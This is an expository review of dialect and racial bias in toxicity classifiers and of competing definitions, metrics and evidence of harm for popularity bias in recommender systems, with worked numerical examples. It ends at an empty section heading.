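Xia and colleagues treated it as a classifier's reliance on dialect. They used adversarial training, in which two parts of a program work against each other. An encoder H turns a tweet x into numbers, a classifier C uses the numbers to predict the abuse label y, and an adversary D uses them to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. After some ordinary training, the program alternates between improving D's guesses and adjusting H and C to minimise

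α × L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

where L measures the size of an error. The first term rewards correct predictions of abuse. The second rewards an encoding from which the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, and α, which they set at 0.05, sets the balance.

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore dialect while it learns from the existing labels. With this method, the share of African American English (AAE) tweets wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7% when the classifier was trained on the 2018 collection by Founta and others. On the 2017 collection, the share wrongly called offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had called 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, which left only 49 non-toxic tweets on which the method could improve. If the existing labels are wrong, the classifier still learns to repeat them.

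Zhou and colleagues looked for errors in the labels instead. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier found the rewritten version harmless, Zhou's team changed the tweet's label. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, then checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, down from 16.8%.

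Relabelling relies on the definition that a tweet should have the same label in either dialect. This test works well for spelling and grammar but less well for slurs, because GPT-3 could remove a slur in translation. In one tweet, it changed the n-word to "guy". Zhou and colleagues warned against using the method in real systems, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE.

They also tried filtering, which kept only the third of the training data that was hardest for a classifier to learn. This lowered the false positive rate for AAE to 13.7%. But on tweets by people who had stated their race, the classifier flagged Black authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, up from 1.74 before filtering. After relabelling, the ratio was 1.53. Filtering therefore reduced the measured bias against the dialect but slightly increased the measured gap between races.

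Another of their methods discouraged the classifier from relying on swear words. The false positive rate fell from 65% to 44% for tweets with swear words, but rose from 10% to 14% for tweets that neutrally mentioned minorities. None of the classifiers they tested was good at detecting insults without swear words, which is what people under attack most need a classifier to do.

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, deliberately used dialect to detect toxicity. If a general classifier labels a tweet toxic and a second program classifies the tweet as AAE, a third program trained on AAE makes the final decision. Xia and colleagues wanted a classifier to ignore dialect, while this design is based on the assumption that dialect is needed to interpret the tweet. The second idea fits better with the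 evidence that people judge AAE less harshly once they know it is AAE.

Halevy and colleagues judged fairness partly by disparate impact, the rate at which a system flags AAE tweets divided by the rate for standard English. This measure doesn't rely on doubtful labels, but it assumes that tweets in both dialects are about equally toxic. On four collections combined, the ratio fell only from 2.85 to 2.78.

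| Remedy | What counts as bias | AAE tweets wrongly flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Xia and colleagues) | Using signs of dialect to predict abuse | 20.9% → 17.7% |
| Relabelling (Zhou and colleagues) | Labelling a tweet differently because of its dialect | 16.8% → 12.7% |
| Ensemble (Halevy and colleagues) | Flagging one dialect more often than another | 22.9% → 18.3% |

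All three rows use the Founta collection, but the classifiers and test tweets differ, so the table can't show which remedy works best. The ensemble's figures are based on about 17 harmless AAE tweets, and the improvement is less than one tweet in an average run.

Halevy and colleagues also read all 17 AAE tweets, from several collections, that their system misclassified in one run. They judged that annotators had mislabelled six of them. Annotators had labelled five tweets toxic that the team considered harmless, and had labelled one non-toxic that mocked someone's mental illness. This supports the suspicion that false positive rates understate the problem, but 17 tweets are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, and the team was judging its own system's mistakes.

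Two of the other errors were tweets that abused Black people. The general classifier had flagged both, but the dialect program misclassified them as AAE and the AAE classifier cancelled the flags. The design creates this risk because the AAE classifier can cancel a flag but cannot add one. None of the three teams separately measured how often their remedies missed attacks on Black people, although detecting such attacks was part of the classifiers' purpose.

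### The end of Perspective

These remedies date from a period when developers trained a small classifier on a fixed set of labels. Perspective, the best-known service of that period, handled up to 500 million requests a day. It is still running in early December 2026 but closes at the end of the month, and its closure notice offers customers no help moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review found that Perspective's definition of toxicity was unclear from the start. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if either part was true. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave, because a 2025 experiment found that people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

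Jigsaw also did not document who the annotators were. Outsiders could show that Perspective over-flagged AAE and explain whom this harmed, but they could not find out whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

Perspective's errors also spread to language models, because companies including Google used it to filter toxic text out of training data. It over-flagged AAE and writing by gay and transgender people, so the filter removed more of that text, and the resulting models may process it less accurately. Researchers then used Perspective to score some of these models' output, but those scores could not show what the filter had removed.

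### Moderation models in 2026

Developers now have several replacements, but some still use the old definition. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that classify text according to a written policy. A forum could write a policy that allows reclaimed slurs and forbids claims that one race is inferior. Someone at the forum would have to decide what counts as harm, and the model might not follow even a clear policy.

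In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. All five missed too much hate that contained no obvious slurs, and often treated words such as "black" as evidence of hate. They also too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

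In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of five open systems in eleven languages, using sentences that researchers had written to check hate-speech software. The harmless sentences were difficult on purpose. Some mentioned minorities or quoted hate in order to condemn it, and others used swear words for emphasis. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words. These are the results for English:

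| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The guard models protect targets much better than the older methods. PolyGuard misses almost no hate, but it flags more harmless sentences than the keyword list does. A platform would choose PolyGuard if it counted only missed attacks, and the larger Qwen3Guard if it counted only wrongful removals.

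Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The larger Qwen3Guard reached 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87, while the human annotators reached 0.99 on a comparable measure. Since the two models rank sentences about equally well, their opposite errors probably come largely from different thresholds for calling a sentence hateful, like the invented forum's choice between 0.5 and 0.8.

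In some languages, the models often flagged harmless sentences and also missed hateful ones. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones. It missed 40% of the hateful sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters. The larger Qwen3Guard was much better than the small one at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

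Sabadin and colleagues argue that silencing and missed abuse both happen because software classifies a message by its words instead of by what it does to someone. They propose that systems look for acts such as threatening or isolating a person. Their results show that current open systems often fail to make this distinction, but they did not test a system built on their proposal. All three disclose that they work for or advise a company that develops such systems.

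The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to chatbots, and they are much smaller than the best general models of late 2026. Because the test did not include a separate set of AAE posts, it can't show whether the newest moderation software still removes harmless AAE posts more often than harmless posts in other kinds of English.

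## Popularity bias: competing definitions

Researchers use the term popularity bias for a recommender system's tendency to favour items that already have many interactions, but they disagree about how much favour is too much and about whether the bias is in the system or its data. The harm is harder to identify than when a toxicity classifier removes a harmless post, which clearly costs the post's author something. When a music service suggests a hit, the song may be just what the listener wants.

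### How popular items gain from past interactions

A recommender system chooses a few items from a large catalogue to show each user. Most recommenders learn from interactions, such as plays, clicks, purchases and ratings. A common method, collaborative filtering, suggests items that people with similar histories have liked. Many systems do this by giving every user and every item a vector, which is a list of numbers. In training, they adjust the vectors so that each user's vector points in much the same direction as those of the items the user chose. The score of an item for a user is then

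(length of the user's vector) × (length of the item's vector) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors.

Meehan and Pauwels (2025) explain in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* that popular items have longer vectors because training uses them more often. Suppose the vectors for a listener and an obscure song each have length 1, and the vector for a hit has length 3. If the cosine of the angle with the listener's vector is 0.5 for the hit and 0.9 for the obscure song, their dot products with it are 1.5 and 0.9, so the hit ranks higher even though it matches the listener's taste less well.

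Missing data also disadvantage obscure items. Someone who has never played a song may dislike it or may never have come across it, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) points out that records of plays and clicks do not distinguish between the two. A system that treats every unplayed song as unwanted will underrate songs that few people have heard.

Chen and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop. Users interact mainly with what the system shows them, and the system learns from those interactions what to show next. A song that gets a little extra exposure this month will have more plays in next month's training data. In several simulations they cite, popular items became more popular over time and the rest became less popular. But in a 2015 simulation by Dietmar Jannach and others, some algorithms increased the concentration on popular items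 and others reduced it.

Some items would be popular without any recommender. Abdollahpouri and Mansoury (2020), in *Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation*, give the example of Shakira, who was famous before streaming services existed. A play count does not show how many plays came from earlier recommendations.

### What researchers have counted as popularity bias

Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and found no agreed definition. Some researchers apply the term to the training data. Zhao and others (2022) wrote that such data usually have "severe popularity bias" because interactions are unevenly distributed among items. Most catalogues have a few very popular items and a long tail of items with few interactions. By this definition, a shop's sales records can have popularity bias before the shop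 has recommended anything. Klimashevskaia and colleagues distinguish the data from the recommendations, since some products sell better simply because they are good, cheap or well advertised.

Other researchers object to any emphasis on popular items. In 2017, Himan Abdollahpouri, Robin Burke and Bamshad Mobasher complained that recommenders typically emphasise popular items much more than long-tail items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) still counts a recommender as more biased the more popular its recommendations are on average. In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024), Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel compare the 2017 view to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. For songs, that would mean assuming listeners want the average obscure song as much as the average hit.

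Abdollahpouri and Mansoury proposed a weaker condition, under which a system has popularity bias if it recommends popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant". Chen and colleagues adopted this definition, and *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) and Meehan and Pauwels use almost the same words. In practice, researchers usually treat recommendations as warranted when they are proportional to an item's past interactions. In one of Abdollahpouri and Mansoury's tests, some items that about 40% of users had rated were recommended to about 70% of users.

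A new item has no past interactions from which to judge how often it should be recommended. Meehan and Pauwels studied systems that predict demand for new items from their descriptions and pictures. In a test on Amazon electronics, one system gave 27.6% of the places in users' top 20 to 50 of 12,601 products that it had not seen in training, and never showed 1,326 of the others. The favoured products often resembled bestsellers, but some had only a handful of interested buyers. Meehan and Pauwels could tell because they had held back the real interactions with these products, but a company launching a new product has no such data.

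In 2021, Ludovico Boratto and others added users' interests to the definition of popularity bias, describing recommenders as suggesting popular items more than niche ones "even when the latter would be of interest". Under this definition, leaving out an obscure song counts as popularity bias only if the listener would have liked it.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues define popularity bias by its impact. A recommender has this bias when it focuses on popular items so much that it limits the system's value or harms some stakeholders. They point out that recommending popular items can be useful, for example when a service has no data on a new user.

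Lichtenberg and colleagues started from this definition when they tested language models as film recommenders, but they needed a measure they could calculate. They argued that popular recommendations begin to limit value or do harm when they are, on average, more popular than the items in the user's history. Recommendations that are less popular than the history have negative popularity bias, which they consider equally undesirable. This criterion is much more precise, but it covers only one stakeholder, the user. It also assumes that users start to lose out at exactly that point, which the study did not test.

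Some recent papers still don't specify a standard for judging popularity bias. *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) defines it as the "disproportionate promotion" of widely consumed or highly rated items, without specifying what the promotion should be in proportion to. It suggests removing one very popular item and treating a marked drop in performance as evidence of bias, but performance would also drop if many users simply liked the item.

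### Formulas and the definitions they fit

In the formulas below, n is the number of items in the catalogue and s(i) is the number of interactions with item i. For each group of items g, such as hits, p(g) is the group's share of all interactions and q(g) is its share of recommendation slots.

| Metric | Formula | Definition it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of interactions | Σ (2k − n − 1) s(k) ÷ (n Σ s(k)), with items numbered k = 1 to n from least to most popular | Skewed training data |
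| Average recommendation popularity | Mean of s(i) over recommended items | Emphasis on popular items as such |
| Coverage | Number of different items recommended ÷ n | Emphasis on popular items as such, but only loosely |
| Popularity deviation | Σ abs(q(g) − p(g)) ÷ number of groups | Recommending popular items more than their popularity warrants |
| Popularity-rank correlation | Spearman correlation between s(i) and the item's place in the ranking, among items the user likes | Passing over niche items a user would like |
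| Popularity lift | (mean s of recommendations − mean s of history) ÷ mean s of history | Recommendations more popular than the user's history |
| Log popularity difference | Mean log s of recommendations − mean log s of history | Recommendations more popular than the user's history |

No formula fits the impact-based definition, because interaction counts do not record what anyone lost.

Coverage is an imprecise measure of popularity bias because it does not account for which items the system recommends. A service that showed everybody the same ten obscure songs would have the same coverage as one that showed everybody the same ten hits. Researchers also apply the Gini index to recommendations instead of interactions, where it has the same weakness.

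Lichtenberg and colleagues designed the log popularity difference because a few blockbusters can dominate an ordinary average. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) object that it depends on the size of the dataset. But it doesn't change if every item's count grows by the same factor, because that adds the same amount to both averages, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

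Their other, stronger objection is that the averages can match even when someone who likes both blockbusters and very obscure films receives only moderately popular ones. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of popularity in a user's history with that in the recommendations. For several fractions τ, they take the popularity level below which that fraction of the recommendations falls, and find the fraction τ̂ of the user's past items that are no more popular than that. Their popularity calibration error is the average of (τ − τ̂)², which is zero when τ̂ equals τ for every fraction tested.

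The choice of metric can change which of two recommenders looks more biased. Across 16 sets of results, Lichtenberg and colleagues found that popularity lift and the log difference largely agreed with each other, but both correlated negatively with measures of how concentrated popularity was.

### Two recommenders and a niche listener

Suppose a music service has 100 hits with 600 plays each and 800 niche songs with 50 plays each, so hits get 60% of the 100,000 plays. Recommender A gives hits 60% of its slots, and recommender B gives them 80%. The last row of the table is for a listener whose plays, like the service's, are 60% hits.

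| Definition | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed training data | Biased: the Gini index is 0.49 | The same, because the data are the same |
| Emphasis on popular items as such | Biased: a hit gets 12 times as many slots as a niche song, and average popularity is 380 | More biased: 32 times as many slots, and average popularity is 490 |
| More than popularity warrants | Not biased: the deviation is 0 | Biased: the deviation is 0.2 |
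| Passing over niche items a user would like | Unknown without users' tastes | Unknown without users' tastes |
| Lost value or harm to a stakeholder | Unknown without evidence of a loss | Unknown without evidence of a loss |
| More popular than the user's history | Not biased: the lift is 0% | Biased: the lift is 29% |

A gives hits 60% of its slots, though they are only 11% of the catalogue. This is biased if any emphasis on popular items counts as bias, but not if bias means more emphasis than popularity warrants, because hits also get 60% of plays. The feedback loop weakens the second conclusion. If hits had 50% of plays until an earlier recommender pushed them to 60%, then A is "proportional" only if we count the earlier system's effect as the listeners' own choice.

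Suppose a listener whose history is 90% niche songs joins the service, and each recommender gives her the same mix it gives everyone else. The average popularity of the songs in her history is 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 50 = 105, so recommender A's average of 380 is a lift of 262%, and B's average of 490 is a lift of 367%. One listener hardly changes the service's totals, so A still gives hits the exposure their popularity warrants, but it is strongly biased when measured against her own history.

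To apply Boratto's definition, we also need to know what she would enjoy. Suppose she would like 20 songs she has not heard, 18 niche songs and two hits. In a list of ten, A includes six hits, at least four of which she won't like, and leaves out at least 14 niche songs she would like. B wastes at least six places. Both are biased against niche songs by this definition. Whether either recommender harms her, or makes the service less valuable to her, depends on why she uses it. She loses something if she wants to discover music, but perhaps not if she wants to know what her friends are playing.

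Suppose that three in eight of the service's listeners are like her, and the other five play hits 90% of the time. Hits still make up 60% of all plays. B's lift for the hit fans is −10%, so although B favours hits overall, it gives most listeners fewer hits than they usually play. A third recommender, C, could match each listener's history, with 10% hits for the niche fans and 90% for the others. C would give hits 60% of slots overall, the same as A, so that total can't be used to tell them apart.

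Real systems can differ in the same way. Abdollahpouri and Mansoury found that one older method, tested on the MovieLens 1M collection of film ratings, took nearly all its recommendations from the most popular films, even for users with the most niche tastes. Schirmer and colleagues tested a newer kind of recommender on the same collection and two others, and its recommendations were mostly a little less popular than the items in users' histories. Researchers therefore can't assume in advance whether a system's recommendations will be more or less popular than users' histories. The studies used different measures as well as different algorithms, so they don't show that newer systems have solved the problem.

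A remedy for one kind of popularity bias can make another worse. Using records of places people visited in Tokyo, Schirmer and colleagues steered a recommender away from popular places for all users. Recommendations became less popular on average, but the calibration error rose from 0.210 to 0.509. When they adjusted popularity separately for each user, the error fell slightly from 0.210 to 0.200.

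Picking films at random would satisfy someone who objects to any emphasis on popular ones. But in Lichtenberg and colleagues' tests, random picks had a log popularity difference of −4.02, by far the largest mismatch of any method, because people mostly watch films that are much more popular than average. A score near zero doesn't mean that the recommendations are good. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 0.39, while a conventional method that compares users scored 0.63. Yet when the researchers held back a film from a user's history, the conventional method included it in its top ten 41% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8%.

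### What the 123 papers assumed

Most of the papers that Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed treat a focus on popular items as a problem in itself. They commonly describe popularity bias as recommending popular items too much or giving long-tail items too little exposure. Only a few mention that the long-tail items should be relevant to the user. Many list possible harms, such as less variety for users or missed sales for a business, but few discuss at what point popularity bias becomes harmful in the service they study. Some give no clear reason for studying popularity bias.

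Researchers often test something other than the harm they describe. Several papers warn that popular items will become even more popular, but many of these papers measure recommendations only once, so they cannot detect change over time. Others name fields where popularity bias might be especially harmful, then run their experiments on film ratings, where the harm is less obvious. They use film ratings partly because public data on job recommendations and health care are scarce.

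The thresholds can also be arbitrary. Researchers have defined popular items as the top 20%, 10% or 1% of a catalogue, mostly by rule of thumb. An algorithm that moves recommendation slots from the top 1% of items to the next 9% would reduce popularity bias under the 1% threshold but leave it unchanged under the other two.

Of the 123 papers, 56 address fairness, and some equate giving popular items less exposure with making a system fairer. Klimashevskaia and colleagues object that an item may be unpopular because it is not very good or because few people like that kind of item. Giving such items more exposure would make a system fairer only if there were some further reason they deserved it.

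Very few researchers have run user studies. The survey counts four papers that include them, all from 2015 or earlier, although it also describes two from 2023. The 2023 studies found that popularity metrics often did not correlate well with what users noticed. Nearly all the other evidence comes from experiments on stored data, which can measure how popular the recommended items are but not whether users mind their popularity.

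### Whether the impact-based definition is precise enough

The impact-based definition addresses the main fault of these papers, because applying it requires looking for a loss. But Klimashevskaia and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure popularity, where the bias comes from and how long its effects may take to appear. They also do not specify what to compare a recommender with. B limits the value of the service for the niche listener compared with C, but B comes closer than A to what a hit fan usually plays.

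The phrase "some of the involved stakeholders" makes the definition very broad. Read literally, the definition would apply to almost any recommender that shows hits, since some lesser-known musician would usually be better off if it showed fewer. It also covers quite different harms. Klimashevskaia and colleagues include social networks that spread misinformation because it attracts so much attention. The people misled have little in common with a musician who loses plays, and showing them more obscure posts might not help.

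A loss is not necessarily a wrong, either. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear what moral claim they were addressing. In many of the papers, it found no sign of a public debate about questions such as whether recommending niche films is fair, whereas people do argue publicly about discrimination in job recommendations. Klimashevskaia and colleagues accept that a claim of unfairness needs a moral argument. One of their examples is a group of musicians who, for historical or social reasons, have not had the same chance as others to reach an audience.

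Including harm in the definition also has a practical drawback. Under the impact-based definition, a team could not call B biased until it had evidence of a loss, which might take years to collect. With the vocabulary that Ekstrand and colleagues proposed, the team could report that B gives hits 20 percentage points more than their share of plays, and then argue about whether this is unfair.

The definition is therefore most useful as a starting point for a fuller claim. A critic could claim on behalf of the niche listener that B gives her eight hits in every ten songs although hits make up one in ten of the songs she plays, that she discovers less music she enjoys than she would with C, and that this is wrong because the service promised her personal recommendations. The claim would be false if listeners like her discovered just as much music they enjoy with B as with C. A claim on behalf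 of musicians would need other evidence, such as how many of the people who would like a song ever hear it, and a reason why the musician is owed those listeners.

Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, argue that starting with users is practical because platforms care about their users' experience, while small creators have little power to demand changes. The researchers also expect better matching to help creators, which it might if songs reach people who are more likely to enjoy them. But in the invented service, switching from A to C leaves niche musicians with the same 40% of slots. Schirmer and colleagues' own method also left the average popularity of recommendations roughly unchanged, so it mostly altered which users saw popular items and which saw niche ones.

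## Popularity bias: who is harmed and what the evidence shows

Critics of popularity bias say it harms users, musicians, sellers and even the platforms that run recommenders. These groups would lose different things, and the evidence is better for some of the losses than for others.

### Film viewers with niche tastes

Users may receive recommendations that suit other people better. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, looked for this in MovieLens 1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They counted the most-rated 20% of films as popular and ranked viewers by the share of popular films in their histories. They called the bottom fifth "niche" viewers, who gave more than half of their ratings to less popular films. The top fifth were "blockbuster-focused" viewers, whose histories averaged more than 85%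 popular films, and the rest were "diverse".

The researchers held back a fifth of the ratings, trained four common algorithms on the rest and had each one recommend ten films per viewer. All four gave every group a larger share of popular films than its history contained, and the gap was largest for niche viewers. SVD++ matched people's histories more closely than the other three. Since the researchers had tuned all four to be about equally accurate, at least some of the mismatch was avoidable.

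Part of the difference between groups comes from how the metric is calculated. Abdollahpouri and colleagues used popularity lift, the percentage by which recommendations are more popular than the items in people's histories. Suppose a service shows everyone the same ten films, each rated by 40% of viewers. The lift is 300% for someone whose past films were rated by an average of 10% of viewers, but only 60% for someone whose past films were rated by an average of 25%. Any recommender that ignores personal taste will therefore score worst on this metric for niche viewers.

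It is also unclear whether these viewers wanted fewer popular films. The niche group had rated the most films, and the researchers point out that people who rate many films eventually run out of popular ones. Someone who moved on to obscure films for this reason may like both kinds equally. The researchers assumed that viewers expected recommendations similar to the films they had already rated, and left other measures of satisfaction to future work.

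### Differences by age and gender

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) tested whether recommenders are equally accurate for people of different ages and genders. In two datasets, it found differences in accuracy that sometimes, but not always, corresponded to group size. A recommender that works worse for women would cause a quality-of-service harm, which is unfair because women who pay the same subscription as men should get an equally good product.

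*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2022) repeated the test with a different algorithm. The researchers used MovieLens 1M and records of about 359,000 listeners from the music site Last.fm, of whom 67% were men and 24% women. They held back a fifth of the items each test user had chosen and checked how high the algorithm ranked them. The algorithm did better for men than for women on both datasets, although the gender gap was not significant on every measure of accuracy. It also tended to do worse for older users.

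Popularity may explain some of this, but the evidence is mixed. In the film data, people who liked popular films got more accurate recommendations. In the music data, listeners with very mainstream or very unusual tastes got more accurate recommendations than those in between. Neophytou and colleagues suggest that a system can serve unusual listeners by recommending artists they already play. This explanation is doubtful, because the researchers had removed the test artists from those listeners' training data. People who used the services more also got more accurate recommendations, but others may have used them less because their recommendations were poor.

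Tests like these count a recommendation as correct only if the person has already chosen the item. Popular items are more likely to be among the recorded choices, so an algorithm can score well by suggesting hits, while an obscure song that a listener would have loved counts as a mistake. Ekstrand and colleagues (2018) warn that this flaw probably interacts badly with demographic differences. The gender gap therefore shows that the algorithms were worse at predicting women's recorded choices, but not how much women liked the recommendations they received.

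A gap between groups can also appear without anyone getting worse service than before. *The demographics of cool popularity and recommender performance* found that several algorithms were more accurate for dominant groups but no better for other users. Someone who believes that every group deserves equal service would object to adopting such an algorithm, but someone who asks only whether it leaves anybody worse off would not.

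### What forty music listeners noticed

In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40 Spotify users, giving each of them three personal lists of 25 songs in random order. One list came from a conventional algorithm. For another, the researchers re-ranked that algorithm's suggestions to match the mix of popular and obscure songs in the listener's profile, and for the third they reserved places for obscure songs. Here "obscure" means the least-played songs, which make up 76% of the catalogue but get only 20% of interactions.

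| | Share of obscure songs | Average popularity (listeners per song) |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' profiles | 36% | 688 |
| Conventional list | 0% | 661 |
| List matched to the profile | 28% | 604 |
| List with reserved places | 81% | 179 |

The conventional list left out the obscure songs entirely. Popularity lift would not have revealed this bias towards popular songs, because the songs on the list were slightly less popular on average than those in the profiles.

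Participants chose five songs from each list for their own playlists and then answered questions about the list. Their satisfaction did not differ significantly between the lists, and the kind of list accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in their answers. They noticed no difference between the matched list and the conventional one, but they found the list with reserved places less popular and less familiar. Familiar songs made a list seem better, but unfamiliar ones gave people more of a sense of discovery, which was the strongest predictor of satisfaction.

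Ungruh and colleagues conclude that a service can promote lesser-known songs without harming its users. Their results also give little reason to think that the conventional list was harming anyone. Nineteen participants had niche tastes, and if the missing songs had bothered them much, the matched list should have done better.

However, a study of 40 people can miss a moderate difference. It included no mainstream listeners, who might have disliked a list of obscure songs, and the researchers asked participants to look for new music, which is when obscure songs are most welcome. Spotify also provided only each person's top 50 songs, so the researchers added hundreds more from Spotify's own recommendations. The "matched" list was therefore partly matched to Spotify's predictions of the listener's taste.

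### Musicians who get little exposure

Schirmer and colleagues argue that a music recommender that hides lesser-known artists reduces their income, because streaming services typically pay musicians according to how often people play their music. They add that musicians may start making the kind of music the algorithm recommends. To measure any loss of income, researchers would have to compare what the same musicians earn under different recommenders. The usual experiments on stored data can measure only exposure.

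Even a proven loss of exposure would not be an injustice without some reason why the musician was owed more listeners.

The case is different when past injustice has held a group back. Suppose radio stations refused for years to play records by women. Women's songs would have fewer plays because of discrimination, and a recommender that learned from play counts would suggest them less often, even to listeners who had never heard those stations. The low exposure results from a wrong, so a critic can object to it without a new theory of what musicians deserve. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed musicians and found that gender fairness was one of their main concerns, and that they wanted recommenders to give women more exposure.

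The critic would still have to show that the recommendations have a gender gap, because a gap in the play counts does not prove it. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) points out that recommenders do not always reproduce the patterns in their data. The service might also reply that it did not cause the past discrimination and has no duty to repair it. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for compensation, but a weaker one to a request that it stop adding to the disadvantage.

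Calling low exposure a harm requires a further argument, and the strongest is that items of equal merit can receive unequal exposure. Neophytou and colleagues describe unfairness to producers as unequal exposure for items of comparable relevance. If the same listeners would enjoy two songs equally, but one got an early place on a playlist and the feedback loop then amplified its lead, luck decided which musician earned a living. A service could test whether the songs have equal merit by recommending both to similar listeners. If listeners skipped the neglected song much more often, the claim of equal merit would fail.

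The stakes can also affect how strong a claim to exposure is. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions recommenders for jobs and dating, where the "items" are people. A job seeker whom the system never shows to an employer has a better claim to some minimum exposure than a song does, because she may have no other way of getting an interview.

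Abdollahpouri and colleagues make a different argument, that recommending lesser-known items benefits society because a market dominated by a few famous names leaves less room for innovation. This may be a good reason for a service to promote variety, but it doesn't entitle any particular musician to an audience, since the service could provide the same variety by promoting someone else.

### A shop where everyone sold more

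The best evidence about sellers and platforms comes from *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017), which analysed a two-week experiment that a large North American retailer ran on its Canadian website in August 2013. The experiment covered 1.1 million visitors and 82,290 products. About a tenth of the visitors saw a panel of products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed. Another tenth saw products that buyers of the item had also bought, and the rest saw no recommendations.

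Recommendations based on purchases raised the number of items per buyer by 5%, from 2.44 to 2.56. They also concentrated sales. The shop's best-selling detailed product category accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% among visitors who saw no recommendations, and the top five accounted for 14.5% instead of 10.0%. In the home and pets department, the Gini index, which is higher when sales are more concentrated, rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

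With recommendations, some shoppers bought from more categories than they otherwise would have, and individual shoppers did not clearly buy a narrower range of things. But the recommendations led similar people to the same categories, so the shop's total sales became less diverse.

Niche categories also sold more with recommendations than without, but popular categories gained more. The evidence for the niche gain is weaker than the evidence for concentration because Lee and Hosanagar compared running totals of sales. Each total includes all the earlier ones, so a standard significance test overstates the certainty of the result.

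Whether this harmed niche sellers depends on the comparison. Suppose recommendations raise a niche seller's sales from 100 to 103 and a popular seller's from 1,000 to 1,060. The niche seller's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 8.9%, but she earns more than she would without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar suggest that higher volume could help her by lowering her costs, while a smaller share could hurt her if fewer shoppers think of her products. She might also have done better under a recommender that spread sales more evenly, but the retailer did not test one. To call the result an allocative harm, a critic would have to explain why she was entitled to such a recommender or to a constant share of a growing market.

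Some products in the less popular half of the categories may also lose buyers to other products, even when total sales across that half rise. The sellers of those products would have a better case that they were harmed than the group as a whole.

The shop sold more during the two-week experiment. Schirmer and colleagues list several ways popularity bias might hurt a platform, including bored users leaving, creators going elsewhere and legal liability, but all of these could take longer than two weeks to appear. Shoppers bought more, but nobody asked them whether the products suited them better. The experiment is good evidence that common recommenders make sales less diverse, but it doesn't show that anyone was clearly worse off as a result.

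### The case for recommending popular items

Many items are popular because they are good, and hiding them doesn't help users. People also like recognising some of what they see, as participants in Ungruh and colleagues' study did. Popular items are a reasonable choice for new users, because the service doesn't yet have data on their taste.

Popularity is an imperfect sign of quality. *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?* (2011) describes a field experiment on a website that listed wedding services. When the site displayed popularity figures, vendors with narrow appeal attracted more visits than equally popular vendors with broad appeal. The proposed explanation is that a specialist with as many customers as a generalist is probably better, because fewer people were looking for the specialist's service in the first place. A recommender that ranks items by raw counts would therefore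 underrate good niche items.

These are strong arguments against treating every recommendation of a hit as a fault, but they are weaker against more specific complaints. The new user's history grows with every song she plays, so after a few weeks the service has less excuse for recommending the same songs to her as to everyone else. The argument from quality also fails where discrimination has kept play counts low, because the counts then partly measure the discrimination.

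### Different harms, different remedies

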